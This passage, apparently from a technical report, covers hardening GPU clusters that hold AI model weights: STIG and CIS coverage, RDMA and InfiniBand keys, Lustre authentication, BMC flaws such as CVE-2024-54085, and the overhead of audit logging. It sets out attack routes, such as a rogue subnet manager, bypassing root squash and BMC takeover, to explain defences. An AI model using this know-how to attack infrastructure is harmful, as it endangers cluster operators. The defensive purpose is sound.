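CDI does not prevent all breakouts. It still runs helper programs for some setup steps, and one of those programs contained CVE-2025-23266. In toolkit versions before 1.17.5, that flaw affected only systems that used CDI. An operator who had switched to CDI to avoid the 2024 flaw would have needed the 2025 patch.

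CDI became the default in Toolkit 1.18.0, which is newer than the fixes for all three flaws, so a cluster with current software and default settings should be safe from them. The configuration in the Repo1 report had CDI turned off and a GPU Operator version in the affected range, even though its images came from a military hardening programme.

### Sharing one GPU

A small job may need only part of a GPU, so operators sometimes let several containers share one. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature of many NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, divides the chip into as many as seven parts. Each part has its own processing units and share of memory and cache. A job in one part can't use up another part's memory, and most faults stay within the part where they occur.

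With time-sharing, containers take turns using the whole GPU and share its memory. Each process still has its own address space, so one job can't directly read another's data. But one job can use so much memory that another fails, and a serious fault can stop both. Jobs also share caches, which gives a hostile program more opportunity to learn about another job from timing.

MIG is the better choice if the jobs belong to people who don't trust one another. It doesn't protect against a container breakout, because all MIG instances share the same driver and host kernel. Setting it up also adds a privileged component, the GPU Operator's MIG Manager, which may have to stop and restart services on the host, according to comments in the Repo1 configuration. A job that handles valuable weights is safer on a node of its own.

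Neither the Kubernetes STIG nor the CIS Kubernetes Benchmark appears to have a rule on GPU sharing. The closest published requirement is in NIST's overlay for supercomputers, which calls for clearing an accelerator's memory between users. That requirement applies when one job follows another and doesn't specify which jobs may share a GPU at the same time.

A cluster operator can write the missing rule in the same form as a STIG rule. The check would read the GPU Operator's sharing settings on each node, and the node would have a finding if it offered time-shared GPUs to more than one project. The fix would be to turn on MIG, assign whole GPUs or reserve the node for one project.

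## Networks, storage and management controllers

A scanner that runs on a GPU node checks that node's files and settings, but not the switches between nodes, the servers that store the model weights or the node's own baseboard management controller (BMC). An intruder who controls one of these may not need to log in to the node.

### Switches and routers

According to NIST, DISA's STIG for Cisco's NX-OS, the operating system on Nexus data-centre switches, has three parts. A June 2026 STIG Viewer list gives the number of rules in each.

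| Part | Rules | Typical checks |
|---|---|---|
| Switching within one local network | 22 | Unused ports are off, and server ports reject messages that only switches should send |
| Routing between networks | 78 | Neighbouring routers authenticate each other, and filters drop packets with false source addresses |
| Device management | 42 | Administrators connect over encrypted links from listed addresses, and the switch logs their changes |

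An administrator checks most of these rules by looking for a particular line in the switch's running configuration. DISA's SRG for managing network devices is less specific because it has to fit any product. One rule in STIG Viewer's copy requires the device to start auditing sessions when it boots, and test results count as proof. Another requires log records for events that each site specifies.

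NIST's *Cisco IOS XE Switch STIG* (2026) and NIST's *Juniper EX Series Switches STIG* (2022) describe the same three-part structure. IOS XE runs on Cisco's Catalyst switches, so a cluster with both Nexus and Catalyst switches needs two STIGs, even though Cisco makes both. CIS Benchmarks for Cisco equipment cover similar topics under different headings: the management plane (logins and logs), the control plane (the messages devices use to run the network) and the data plane (the traffic that passes through the devices).

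These rules make it harder to take over a switch or connect an unauthorized machine. This matters on an AI cluster because whoever controls a switch can copy the traffic that crosses it, and operators often leave internal traffic unencrypted. But the rules don't specify which GPU nodes should be able to reach one another. Some rules may also need testing before operators apply them. Ethernet fabrics for AI rely on flow control and traffic priorities so that switches rarely drop packets, and limits designed for office traffic could slow a training job.

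### Memory access that bypasses the firewall

With remote direct memory access (RDMA), the network card does work that the kernel would normally do:

1. A program on node A registers a block of memory with its network card. The driver fixes the block in place and returns a number called a remote key.
2. The program sends the block's address and remote key to a program on node B.
3. Node B's card sends a read request that contains both.
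4. Node A's card checks the key and sends the data. Node A's kernel takes no part in the transfer.

The host firewall is part of the kernel, so it can't block the request in step 3 or the reply in step 4. It still filters ordinary network traffic on the same cables, such as an SSH login.

RDMA exposes only registered blocks of a node's memory, but network cards can read accelerator memory directly, so a registered block may contain model weights. The remote key is only 32 bits long and normally travels unencrypted. Someone who can watch traffic and forge packets on the fabric may be able to use the key, so the operator needs controls on the fabric.

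### InfiniBand keys and the subnet manager

A program called the subnet manager controls an InfiniBand network. It runs on a server or a switch, finds every device, assigns addresses and sets the routes that switches use to forward packets. It also divides the network into partitions, which are groups of ports that may communicate.

Each packet carries a 16-bit partition key, and the receiving card drops the packet if the key isn't in its table. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit marks the sender as a full or limited member. Two limited members can't communicate. To let projects share storage without reaching each other's nodes, an operator can put the storage servers in a shared partition as full members and the GPU nodes as limited members. Each project's nodes then get a second partition, with full membership, for their own training traffic.

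This separation is not on by default. If OpenSM, the open-source subnet manager, finds no partition file, it gives every port full membership of one default partition. Switches can also enforce partition keys, which is safer than relying on the cards alone, because an intruder with root on a node may be able to reconfigure its card.

A port with a 64-bit management key ignores any command to change its configuration unless the command includes the key. OpenSM's default key is zero, which turns the check off. An intruder with root on one GPU node could then send commands to other ports or start a second subnet manager. The subnet manager with the highest priority, on a scale from 0 to 15, takes control, so the intruder could give theirs a higher priority and rewrite the partitions.

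To prevent this, the operator can set a management key, run the subnet manager only on machines that users can't log in to, and give it the highest priority. The command `sminfo` shows which subnet manager is in charge, so a script can raise an alarm if that changes. These measures are more useful against someone who has broken into a GPU node than against someone who controls a switch, because the keys cross the network unencrypted.

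Ethernet fabrics also support RDMA, usually through a protocol called RoCE, but protect the network differently.

| Task | InfiniBand | Ethernet |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of nodes | Partition keys | Virtual networks (VLANs or VXLANs) and access lists on the switches |
| Control who can reconfigure the network | Management keys and a protected subnet manager | Protected switch logins and authenticated routing messages |
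| Limit access to a block of memory | Remote keys | Remote keys |

For Ethernet, the switch STIGs cover much of the first two rows. They have no settings for InfiniBand's partition or management keys, which Ethernet switches don't use. In their 2024 guide to supercomputer security, Guo and colleagues note that most STIGs are for servers or desktops. They call for a broader library, with matching scanning tools, to cover a supercomputer's varied parts.

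An operator with an InfiniBand fabric should search the current DISA and CIS lists for the exact switch and subnet manager. If nothing fits, the operator can still use the SRG for network devices to configure the switch's logins and logs. The operator has to write the rules for management and partition keys. One rule could report a finding for any port whose management key is zero, and another for any node that belongs to a partition outside its project.

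### How storage servers identify users

On a file system such as Lustre, the GPU node sends a user ID with each request, and by default the storage server accepts that ID without verifying it. An intruder with root on the node can therefore switch to any user's account and open that user's files, including model weights that belong to another project.

Many sites turn on "root squash", which makes the server treat requests from root as if they came from a user with few rights. This prevents some accidents and simple attacks, but an intruder with root access can get around it by switching to an ordinary account.

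Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine that mounts the file system can also forge packets on the high-speed network and possibly gain privileges elsewhere in the cluster. They advise against mounting the file system outside the cluster's security boundary unless the protocol properly authenticates users.

Lustre offers two stronger methods. Kerberos, which issues time-limited electronic tickets, can authenticate both users and machines. A shared secret key proves only that a machine belongs to an approved group, and the server still accepts the user IDs that the machine sends. Either method can also encrypt traffic between the node and the storage server, though this reduces speed somewhat. IBM's Storage Scale, formerly GPFS, likewise lets administrators either authenticate machines only or encrypt their traffic as well.

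Restricting which directories each group of machines can mount is particularly useful for protecting model weights. Lustre can enforce this restriction on the server, so an intruder with root on a node outside the permitted group still can't mount the directory that holds them. The operator should also require authentication, so that a machine can't get access just by taking another machine's network address. A Linux STIG checks a storage server's operating system but not these options, so they need their own rules.

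### What encryption protects on a running system

Storage encryption can happen on the drive, on the network or on the GPU node, and the choice determines who can still read the model weights.

| Type of encryption | Protects against | Who can still read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| On the drive or storage server | Someone who steals or buys a used drive | Anyone who can mount the file system and open the file |
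| Between the storage server and the GPU node | Someone who taps the network | Root on either machine |
| On the GPU node, with a separate key for each user or project | Storage administrators and other projects | Root on a node that has the key |

Once the server unlocks an encrypted drive, the system decrypts every block that an authorised program requests. The encryption does not protect the drive again until the server locks it or loses power, and a storage server may run for months between restarts.

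According to Guo and colleagues, most supercomputer storage supports encryption that is uniform across a file system, which doesn't separate one user's data from another's. They recommend separate keys for individual users or groups, and say that even a system administrator then can't read the data. This is true only if the administrator controls nothing beyond the storage, because a training job has to decrypt the weights on its GPU node, where anyone with root can copy them, or the key, from memory.

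The draft overlay for supercomputers by Guo and colleagues lets a site protect its storage systems in different ways, depending on risk and the effect on speed. This flexibility needs some care on an AI cluster, because valuable checkpoints from late in training often go to the fastest storage, where the operator has the strongest reason to skip encryption.

### Why the BMC overrides host settings

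Someone who controls a BMC can do much of what a person at the server's keyboard could do, from anywhere on the management network. NSA (2023) warns that attackers can use it to alter data on any attached disk and to disable Secure Boot and the Trusted Platform Module, a chip that can record how a machine started. Every operating-system rule depends on the machine having started the intended system with the intended settings, and the BMC can change both.

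NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's attack researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a common BMC firmware package from American Megatrends Inc. (AMI) and wrote nine working exploits. In a test, they took over the BMC, used its remote console to change Linux's startup options, and got a command line on the host without a host password.

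Secure Boot was off on that machine. The researchers confirmed that they could also disable it through the BMC, which could write directly to the chip that stores the host's firmware settings. An intruder with this access could reverse the ban on root logins, turn off SELinux and load unsigned kernel modules. The researchers could also read the host's files because its disk was unencrypted.

Some of these attacks required a BMC account, but an attacker could exploit a memory error in the login code without one. The firmware also lacked standard defences such as randomised memory addresses, which made the error easier to exploit. AMI has since patched the flaws. NVIDIA says its eight-GPU DGX H100 server relies on a BMC, so this kind of flaw is a concern for AI companies too.

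A takeover that needs a restart would interrupt the running job, which gives operators a chance to notice. The restart would also clear the weights from the accelerator's memory, so the intruder would have to wait for the next job to load them. An unexplained restart followed by a normal return to service therefore deserves an investigation.

### CVE-2024-54085

In March 2025, the firmware-security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC SPx, firmware that many server manufacturers use in their BMCs. The flaw is in the firmware's implementation of Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. The BMC accepts some requests without a password if they come from its own host. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* explains that an attacker can get full administrative access by forging part of a web request so that it appears to come from the host.

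INCIBE's *CVE-2024-54085*, an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 on version 4.0 of the standard scale and 9.8 on version 3. Eclypsium's original disclosure, *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, gives a version 4.0 score of 9.4 for a BMC that attackers can reach only from an adjacent network. Keeping BMCs off the internet greatly reduces the number of possible attackers, but the flaw remains critical if an attacker is already inside the network.

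*CVE-2024-54085*, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists versions 12.x before 12.7 and 13.x before 13.5 as affected. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on devices from three manufacturers, including the HPE Cray XD670, which HPE sells with eight GPUs for AI work. The XD670's newest firmware at the time was vulnerable. A search also found roughly 1,000 BMCs on the public internet that might have this flaw or earlier ones.

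Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published. On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities "based on evidence of active exploitation". Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the manufacturer's measures or stop using the product. Eclypsium says this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. The listing confirms that attackers have used the flaw, but it does not show how often, or whether they have used it on AI clusters.

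The repair took longer than an ordinary software update because server manufacturers had to build AMI's patch into their own firmware before customers could install it. Installation also requires downtime, so a cluster operator has to take nodes out of service in groups. The flaw appeared after AMI had patched a similar one from 2023, so a BMC with the earlier patch could still be vulnerable.

### Protecting the BMC

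The basic measure is to put management controllers on a separate network. NSA recommends isolating BMC connections on a virtual network, and Supermicro's *BMC Server Management Feature Guide* (2022) adds that each BMC should accept connections only from known addresses. ATO Pathways' *An Out-of-Band (OOB) management network must be deployed* reproduces a related rule for network devices. The rule requires either a separate management network or staff with console access around the clock.

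A cluster's BMCs need to be isolated from each other as well as from outside networks. Eclypsium says an attacker can also exploit CVE-2024-54085 through the internal connection between the host and its BMC. An intruder with root on one GPU node could take over that node's BMC, then use the management network to attack the other BMCs. Eclypsium warns that someone with this access could make every BMC on the same network segment restart its server repeatedly. The operator should configure the management switches so that BMCs can reach the administrators' machines but not each other, and disable the internal connection if no software needs it.

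Servers often arrive with **default credentials**, which should be replaced with a different, long password for every BMC. NVIDIA's researchers confirmed that IPMI, an older management protocol, still had a weakness from 2013 that discloses a hash (a scrambled form) of a user's password. An attacker can copy the hash and test guesses on another computer, where the BMC can't lock the account. Supermicro offers stronger hashing but still advises blocking IPMI's network port on unsecured networks. Operators who manage servers through Redfish may be able to turn IPMI off.

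These first two measures don't stop attacks like CVE-2024-54085 that skip the password check, so the operator also needs **signed firmware and updates**. A BMC that checks signatures rejects images that the manufacturer didn't sign. It should also refuse to install older versions, which have valid signatures but known flaws. CISA and the NSA advise checking for updates monthly or quarterly, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. A month is too long to wait if attackers are already exploiting a flaw. New servers almost always arrive with old firmware, according to Eclypsium, so they need the same check before they join the cluster.

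Companies that rent whole GPU servers depend on the provider to harden the network, storage and management controllers. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that malicious firmware on a rented server's baseboard management controller (BMC) could survive a change of customer. Reinstalling Linux doesn't remove such firmware, so renters should ask whether the provider verifies or reinstalls BMC firmware between customers.

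### Guides for BMCs and GPU firmware

The main US government guide for BMCs is *Harden Baseboard Management Controllers*, which the NSA and CISA published in June 2023. It applies to servers in general and includes advice on passwords, isolation, updates and monitoring. It also tells operators to follow the manufacturer's instructions, according to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*. Dell, for example, publishes the *iDRAC9 Security Configuration Guide* for the BMCs in its PowerEdge servers.

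A buyer can also use the *Protection Profile for Baseboard Management Controller* (sec-certs copy), which sets requirements for independent laboratories to test. Its objectives include authentication, authorization and firmware validation. A certificate against it would show what a BMC can do, but the operator would still have to configure each BMC.

If DISA has no STIG for a particular BMC, its SRG for network devices is a reasonable starting point, because a BMC has administrator accounts, remote sessions and logs much like a switch's. The operator can script checks for the relevant requirements through Redfish, such as listing every account and comparing the firmware version with an approved one.

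GPU firmware needs separate attention because it is stored on the accelerator, so reinstalling the host's operating system doesn't replace it. On many GPU servers, the BMC also delivers firmware updates to the GPUs, which is another reason to secure the BMC first. NIST's general guidelines on firmware, Special Publication 800-193, cover both BMCs and GPUs. They call for firmware that resists unauthorised changes, detects corruption and can recover a good copy, but these requirements are mainly for manufacturers.

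The advice for operators is more limited. The draft overlay restricts NIST's integrity control, SI-7, to system software, firmware and information, which leaves out programs that users install. The overlay gives no settings for any particular GPU. Guo and colleagues recommend resetting GPUs and checking firmware between jobs as part of cleaning a node. They also suggest working with manufacturers on ways to clear GPUs, and balancing this work against node idle time. The operator can record the approved firmware version for each GPU model, compare it with the installed version between jobs, and keep any node with a mismatch out of service until someone has explained it.

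## What hardening costs and how much it protects

Hardening slows an AI cluster somewhat and takes a lot of staff time. No published study appears to measure how much a full STIG or CIS profile slows a GPU cluster, so operators have to estimate the slowdown from tests of single controls, most of them on ordinary servers. The evidence on how many attacks a baseline prevents is even weaker.

### Which programs slow down

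A program makes a system call when it asks the kernel to do something, such as open a file or start another program. Most hardening rules that affect speed add work to these calls, but programs that mainly calculate make few of them. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023), a study of logging tools, found that processor-heavy programs such as the file compressor 7-Zip produced almost no system-call events.

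A long training run should behave similarly while its GPUs are busy. But the cluster also does work that calls the kernel constantly, such as reading training data from millions of small files, compiling software and starting containers. A single percentage for the whole cluster would hide that difference.

Many rules, such as a ban on root logins or stricter permissions on a configuration file, do not slow running jobs. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), which describes security work on a research supercomputer, makes the same point about many other security measures.

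### Audit logging

The Linux STIGs require audit rules, which make the kernel record certain system calls. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much processor time this kind of recording adds on a 24-core server. A small eBPF program that recorded one type of event added 0.89% when the server accepted 50,000 web connections, 1.13% when it started 50,000 short programs, and 7.27% when it wrote 50,000 files.

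Complete logging tools record far more. In the same study, eAudit, which records 81 kinds of system call, added 5.9% overhead in the network test and 12% in the file test without losing any records. SPADE, which uses Linux's standard audit service, auditd, added 13.4% in the test that started programs and lost 91% to 99% of its records across the tests. SPADE also builds a graph of events from the log, so auditd may not have caused all of that loss.

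*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) found similar losses on virtual machines with 36 processor cores. The paper tested QuickLog2, which modifies auditd so that investigators can detect altered logs. QuickLog2 added between 15.9% and 895.1% to processor time and lost more than 90% of the log data in six of seven stress tests. Zhao and colleagues compared it with their own system, Nitro, which replaces auditd and lost at most about 2%.

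These figures probably overstate a STIG's overhead, because its rules for opening files record only the attempts that the kernel refuses, which are rare on a healthy node. Under lighter conditions, in *APTSHIELD* (2021), turning on auditd lowered an 8-core server's benchmark score by about 0.3%. Lost audit records also matter for security. A node can pass the rule that auditd must be running and still drop most of its records when it is busiest. The command `auditctl -s` shows how many records the kernel has lost, and operators should check this during a real job.

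Operators can reduce the cost by recording less:

- **One container instead of the whole node.** Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and needed records from only one. Recording everything and sorting it later cost 1.66% in the test that started programs. Attaching the recorder to the one container cost 0.45%.
- **Directories instead of single reads.** Guo, Licata and colleagues (2023), in *3rd High-Performance Computing Security Workshop*, report that logging every read slows large parallel file systems. Supercomputer operators at the workshop suggested monitoring whole directories.
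- **No duplicate rules without a reason.** According to Red Hat's *Is there any system performance penalty to enable auditing?*, separate rules for 32-bit and 64-bit programs add overhead without any benefit if the machine runs only 64-bit software. The STIGs ask for both, because an intruder could otherwise avoid the log by making 32-bit calls. An operator who wants to drop the 32-bit rules should first make sure that the kernel refuses such calls.

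An older experiment suggests that careful monitoring can keep a supercomputer's performance loss within acceptable limits. In *Securing the Soft Underbelly of a Supercomputer with BPF Probes*, Wilson (2021) attached eBPF programs to eight busy compute nodes. Performance fell by less than 1% in every set of benchmarks except one, which had inconclusive results. Wilson notes that some sites accept a loss of only about 1% from all security measures combined. That limit would rule out most of the tools above for work that accesses files heavily.

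### Processor-flaw mitigations

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let a program infer the contents of memory it has no permission to read. The main fix for Meltdown, page-table isolation, hides the kernel's memory from ordinary programs, so the processor must switch memory maps at every system call. The RHEL 9 STIG requires page-table isolation. Fixing Spectre required changes to compiled software and to microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor.

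Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown*, tested these mitigations on a supercomputer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The nodes had Intel Haswell processors, a 2014 design, so the results are dated, but few later tests cover such a range of workloads on one machine.

| Work | Slowdown with all mitigations |
|---|---|
| Open 1,000 network connections and send one byte over each | 15%, or 21% with the site's own firewall |
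| Write 10 MB to a local disk, one byte at a time | 50% |
| Write 10 MB to a Lustre file system, one byte at a time | 33% |
| Process images with 16 parallel programs | 21% |
| Train a small image-recognition model with TensorFlow | 16% |

Prout and colleagues chose the network and disk tests as worst cases. The slowdowns in the last two rows are more surprising because those programs make few system calls. Nearly all of that loss came from the microcode. Training was still 15% slower with every software mitigation off, so an operator would have regained almost no speed by disabling them.

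The model was trained on ordinary processors, so the 16% does not carry over to GPUs. *Effect of Meltdown and Spectre Patches on the Performance of HPC Applications* (2018) reports smaller slowdowns for real scientific programs, 2–3% on one node and 5–11% for jobs spread over several. Newer processors have some of the fixes built into the hardware, and remote direct memory access avoids many of the system calls that slowed multi-node jobs. The slowdown on a current GPU cluster is therefore probably smaller, but only a test on the actual nodes would show by how much.

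### SELinux, FIPS mode and encryption

Comparable figures for SELinux, FIPS mode and disk encryption on AI jobs are hard to find. SELinux checks permissions when a program requests access to something through the kernel, so, like audit logging, it should slow long calculations only a little and work with many small files more. FIPS mode can change the speed of encrypted connections and storage by forcing a different algorithm.

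The best available evidence on encryption is the opinion of the operators at the 2023 workshop. They listed software encryption among the least effective controls that significantly affect speed, and hardware encryption among those that are effective and often easy to add. These lists should be read with some caution because antivirus scanning appears in both. For traffic between nodes, Guo and colleagues describe CryptMPI, a library that encrypts messages inside the parallel program. In its developers' tests, this was significantly faster than encrypting them at system level.

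### A hypothetical 2% slowdown

Suppose that hardening makes every job on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs 2% slower. The lost output equals that of 200 GPUs:

10,000 × 0.02 = 200

The slowdown would waste about 1.75 million GPU-hours a year. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $3.5 million, enough to pay several engineers to find and fix the cause.

None of the measurements above supports the 2% figure. Houssel and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues measured extra processor time, and GPU nodes often have spare processor cores. If logging runs on an idle core, the GPUs may lose nothing. But the other nodes wait for the slowest one, so a 2% slowdown on one node can slow the whole run by almost as much. The useful measurement is the time per training step, with and without the baseline, on enough nodes to include that waiting.

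### Staff time

A baseline also needs people to maintain the tests, justify the exceptions and repeat the work whenever the software changes. *Experimenting With Security Compliance Checking Using ReFrame*, by Holanda Rusu, Basso and colleagues, describes this work at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in 2025. The suite has about 1,200 compliance tests. A program converted most of them from an open-source collection of rules, but engineers then had to review the converted tests by hand, adapt them to a second version of Linux and add the centre's own requirements.

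The centre runs the tests in ReFrame, a tool its engineers already used to check that the supercomputer still works at full speed after a change. Coverage was comparable to OpenSCAP's, and the engineers found failures easier to diagnose. The tests start after the machine has booted, so they don't noticeably delay its return to service. Tests that search shared file systems run separately.

Two checks on installed software packages took up most of the running time, about 245 seconds on a test machine. If every GPU node stood idle for that long once a day, the hypothetical cluster would lose 0.28% of its time, equivalent to the output of 28 GPUs. OpenSCAP's STIG guide for Oracle Linux 9 warns that tools that compare files with an earlier snapshot can cause considerable overhead where software changes often, as it does on a research cluster.

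Each failed rule also requires a POA&M entry, a person responsible for the fix and a retest, according to Cabrera (2026) in *Why RLC Pro Hardened starts where others finish*. Cabrera's company sells pre-hardened Linux, so it has an interest in making this burden look heavy, but the steps match the government process.

GPU clusters need more retesting than most systems because each driver update means repeating the container tests, the scan and the review of exceptions. Operators at the 2023 workshop agreed that they needed test systems for this, but said these often cost too much. Many use a small cluster, virtual machines or a section of the main cluster instead. These can show that a container fails to start, but they are less likely to reveal a delay that appears only when thousands of nodes wait for each other.

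Patching is easier on a cluster with many short jobs, because the scheduler can restart each node between jobs without users noticing. A training run that occupies every node for weeks leaves no such gaps, so the operator has to plan updates around its checkpoints.

### The Community Defense Model

The most specific published claim about protection comes from CIS's Community Defense Model. The model covers the CIS Controls, a general list of 18 security practices divided into 153 "Safeguards", rather than the Benchmarks. The Benchmarks are one way to carry out Safeguard 4.1, which is to set up and maintain a secure configuration process.

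CIS built the model in four steps:

1. It used Verizon's yearly report on data breaches to identify the top five types of attack: web-application hacking, misuse by insiders, malware, ransomware and targeted intrusions.
2. For each type, it listed the techniques that attackers use, taken from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques.
3. It matched each technique with the Safeguards that can prevent or detect it.
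4. It calculated the share of techniques that the Safeguards cover.

CIS (2021) put that share at about 86% of all techniques in ATT&CK, up from 83% for the model's first version (CIS, 2020). Across five attack types, a smaller starter set of Safeguards covers between 77% of the techniques used (for malware) and 86% (for web-application hacking and insider misuse), with targeted intrusions at 83%. CIS also calls Safeguard 4.1 a "linchpin" for all five types, which is the model's strongest support for hardening baselines.

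CIS produced the 86% figure on paper, by comparing its own list of Safeguards with a list of attack techniques, and did not test it by attacking machines. The count assumes that an organisation has put the Safeguards in place and that they work. It includes techniques that a Safeguard can only detect, and it does not account for how often attackers use each technique. The figure is therefore not the share of attacks that the Controls stop. That share could be higher, because blocking one step may stop a ten-step attack, or lower, because an attacker may be able to replace a blocked technique with one that isn't blocked.

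The method has some built-in limits. According to Help Net Security's *Cyber defense*, some techniques have no defence, and basic Safeguards such as an inventory of machines may match no technique even though other Safeguards depend on them. According to CIS's *Cyber-Attack Defense*, the mapping dates from 2021 and uses version 8.2 of ATT&CK. It describes attacks on businesses in general, so it provides little information about attacks on GPU software or model weights.

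### Evidence from real systems

No field trial appears to have hardened a random half of a large group of similar GPU nodes and compared break-ins between the two halves. Such a trial would be difficult to run because serious break-ins are rare and companies seldom publish them. A simple comparison between companies would be misleading, since those that harden their servers usually also patch and monitor them better.

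Supporters of baselines often cite incident data instead. Help Net Security states that virtually all successful attacks exploit "poor cyber hygiene". Even if that is true, measuring how much hardening helps also requires data on organisations that weren't breached. If nine out of ten organisations in both groups had weak settings, the data would show no link between weak settings and breaches.

Wilson's experiment is closer to a trial, though it tested monitoring rather than a baseline. Wilson carried out stealthy attacks on the eight nodes while they ran their benchmarks, and the eBPF programs logged every attack. Because Wilson chose both the attacks and the detection programs, the result doesn't show how well the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar intruder.

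An AI company could get better evidence about its own cluster at modest cost by giving testers an ordinary user account on two isolated nodes, one with default settings and one with the baseline applied, and recording how far they get on each in the same number of days. If the testers take over both nodes by the same route, the company knows to fix that route next, regardless of the nodes' compliance scores.

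### The dispute over compliance

Critics object that compliance rewards high scores rather than security. Holanda Rusu and colleagues, who wrote those 1,200 tests, accept much of this. They describe a compliance check as a snapshot that can't account for new threats or malicious insiders, and argue that real attacks often succeed because nobody was monitoring the system. At the 2023 workshop, Ian Lee, who led the work on the TOSS STIG, said that compliance frameworks help but are not enough, and stressed continuous monitoring. Other participants complained that STIGs are all-or-nothing and set fixed values that sites should choose for themselves.

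Audit logging illustrates the objection. The scanner checks that the service is running and the rules are present, but not whether the system loses records under heavy load or whether anyone reads the log. Staff judged on the score have a reason to fix 20 minor findings instead of dealing with the missing records.

Defenders of baselines reply that hardening removes the easiest attacks. Once a factory password is removed, for example, an intruder has to spend time or money on something harder. Holanda Rusu and colleagues go too far when they write that compliance doesn't prevent attacks, because the settings that a compliance check looks for often do prevent them, even though the check itself doesn't. Their description of baselines as "floors" rather than ceilings is more convincing.

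A shared baseline also makes systems comparable. Without one, each team secures its machines differently, and it is hard to tell whether a new node is weaker than the last. Repeated checks against the baseline catch controls that someone turned off to speed up a job, which is a risk on clusters where engineers tune constantly. The checks can also reveal faults unrelated to security, such as unsynchronized clocks that make logs from different nodes hard to follow.

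The objection is strongest where managers use the score as a target and weakest where engineers use the checks as tests. The Swiss centre's approach favours the second use, because the people who keep the machines fast also see when a security setting has changed. For an AI cluster, the low-overhead rules are worth applying everywhere even without a field trial, since most of them add no overhead once they are in the image. A high-overhead rule, such as detailed logging on every GPU node, needs a stronger case: a measured slowdown, a specific attack that it would stop or reveal, and someone to act on the result.

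## AI software that has no baseline of its own

Neither DISA nor CIS appears to publish a baseline for the software that trains and runs models. Cyber Trackr, an unofficial copy of DISA's catalogue with releases up to 30 September 2026, lists 1,101 guides, counting old versions. None of them covers:

- training frameworks such as PyTorch
- notebooks such as Jupyter, web pages in which researchers write and run code
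- Ray, a tool that spreads Python programs over many machines
- inference servers such as vLLM and NVIDIA's Triton, which load a model and answer requests to it
- model registries such as MLflow, which keep track of finished models and their versions.

The catalogue does contain guides for "Sun Ray 4", but that is an old desktop terminal.

The closest product CIS offers is a set of hardened images for AI work. CIS says these images start from a "hardened operating system baseline" and mentions no Benchmark for the AI frameworks inside them.

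Some of the software used with these programs does have a STIG. A model registry often keeps its records in a PostgreSQL database, and DISA's STIG for one edition, Crunchy Data Postgres 16, has 111 rules. An operator can apply all of them and still let every employee download every model, because the registry controls download permissions.

A missing STIG doesn't mean that DISA examined a product and found nothing to harden. An open-source project may lack one because it has no vendor with a reason to ask DISA for it. Lack of funding can also be the reason. DoD Cyber Exchange explains that a guide for Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, went on a list of unfunded STIGs, and refers users to Microsoft's own guide.

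The US Defense Department has published AI guidance (DoD, 2025) that identifies the activities, tools, teams and processes that security staff need during an AI system's life. The department describes it as tailoring guidance and best practices, so an administrator still needs a list of settings for each program.

### Applying a general guide to an inference server

DISA has several product-neutral guides that an operator could use instead, including SRGs for web servers (126 rules), application servers (137) and application programming interfaces (65). The newest, the *General Application (GAPP) Security Requirements Guide* (2026), was released on 5 August and has 163 rules, 15 of them CAT I. It appears to be an early draft, judging by its version number, V1R0.1.

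The guide's rules on access tokens suit an inference server well. An access token is data that a program sends with each request to prove it has permission. Tokens must expire, work only for their intended service and be revocable. But most of these rules refer to an "organization-defined" policy, and testers only check whether the application follows it. The operator therefore has to choose a value, such as a one-hour token lifetime, before anyone can test the rule.

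vLLM shows how much work remains. An administrator can give it an API key, a fixed password that programs send with their requests. The key doesn't expire, and if several people share it, the log can't show which of them made a request. According to vLLM's documentation, the key also protects only some of the server's web addresses. The usual remedy is to put a proxy in front, a separate program that checks each request before passing it on. The proxy can be NGINX, for which DISA has a 32-rule STIG.

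The table applies four general requirements to such a server. The first comes from DISA's new guide and the others from SP 800-53.

| Requirement | Setting | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The proxy demands a short-lived token, and the server accepts connections only from the proxy | Send one request without a token and another straight to the server; both should fail |
| Encryption in transit (SC-8) | The proxy accepts only encrypted connections, and so does the server if it runs on another machine | Try to connect without encryption |
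| Log content (AU-3) | The proxy records the user, time, model, request size and outcome | Send a test request and find it in the log |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | The server runs as an ordinary user, can read only its own model and can't change the files | From inside the container, try to alter the model and to open another one |

These purposes don't require logging the full text of each request. Storing it would help an investigation but also create a second collection of sensitive data to protect.

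When a model spans several machines, the traffic between vLLM nodes is insecure by default, according to vLLM's documentation, which tells operators to isolate the network. The proxy doesn't protect this traffic because the traffic never passes through it.

A DISA CAT I rule also requires multifactor authentication. A person using the model through a web page can meet this requirement by logging in with a smart card. A program that calls the model can't use a smart card, so it needs its own certificate or token. DISA allows service accounts where the application absolutely needs them, provided the authorizing official approves each one.

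### Ray and the disputed flaw

Ray has a service that accepts jobs over the network and runs them on the cluster. In 2023, researchers reported that anyone who could reach this service could run code without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2023-48022, has a severity score of 9.8 in the US National Vulnerability Database, which marks it as disputed.

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, argued that Ray is meant to run other people's code. It told users in its documentation to keep Ray inside a strictly controlled network, so it considered an exposed cluster the operator's mistake. Anyscale described the design fairly, since a login on the job service would still let every authorised user run any code. But a safe default protects people who haven't read the documentation, and operators of other server software now expect at least a password.

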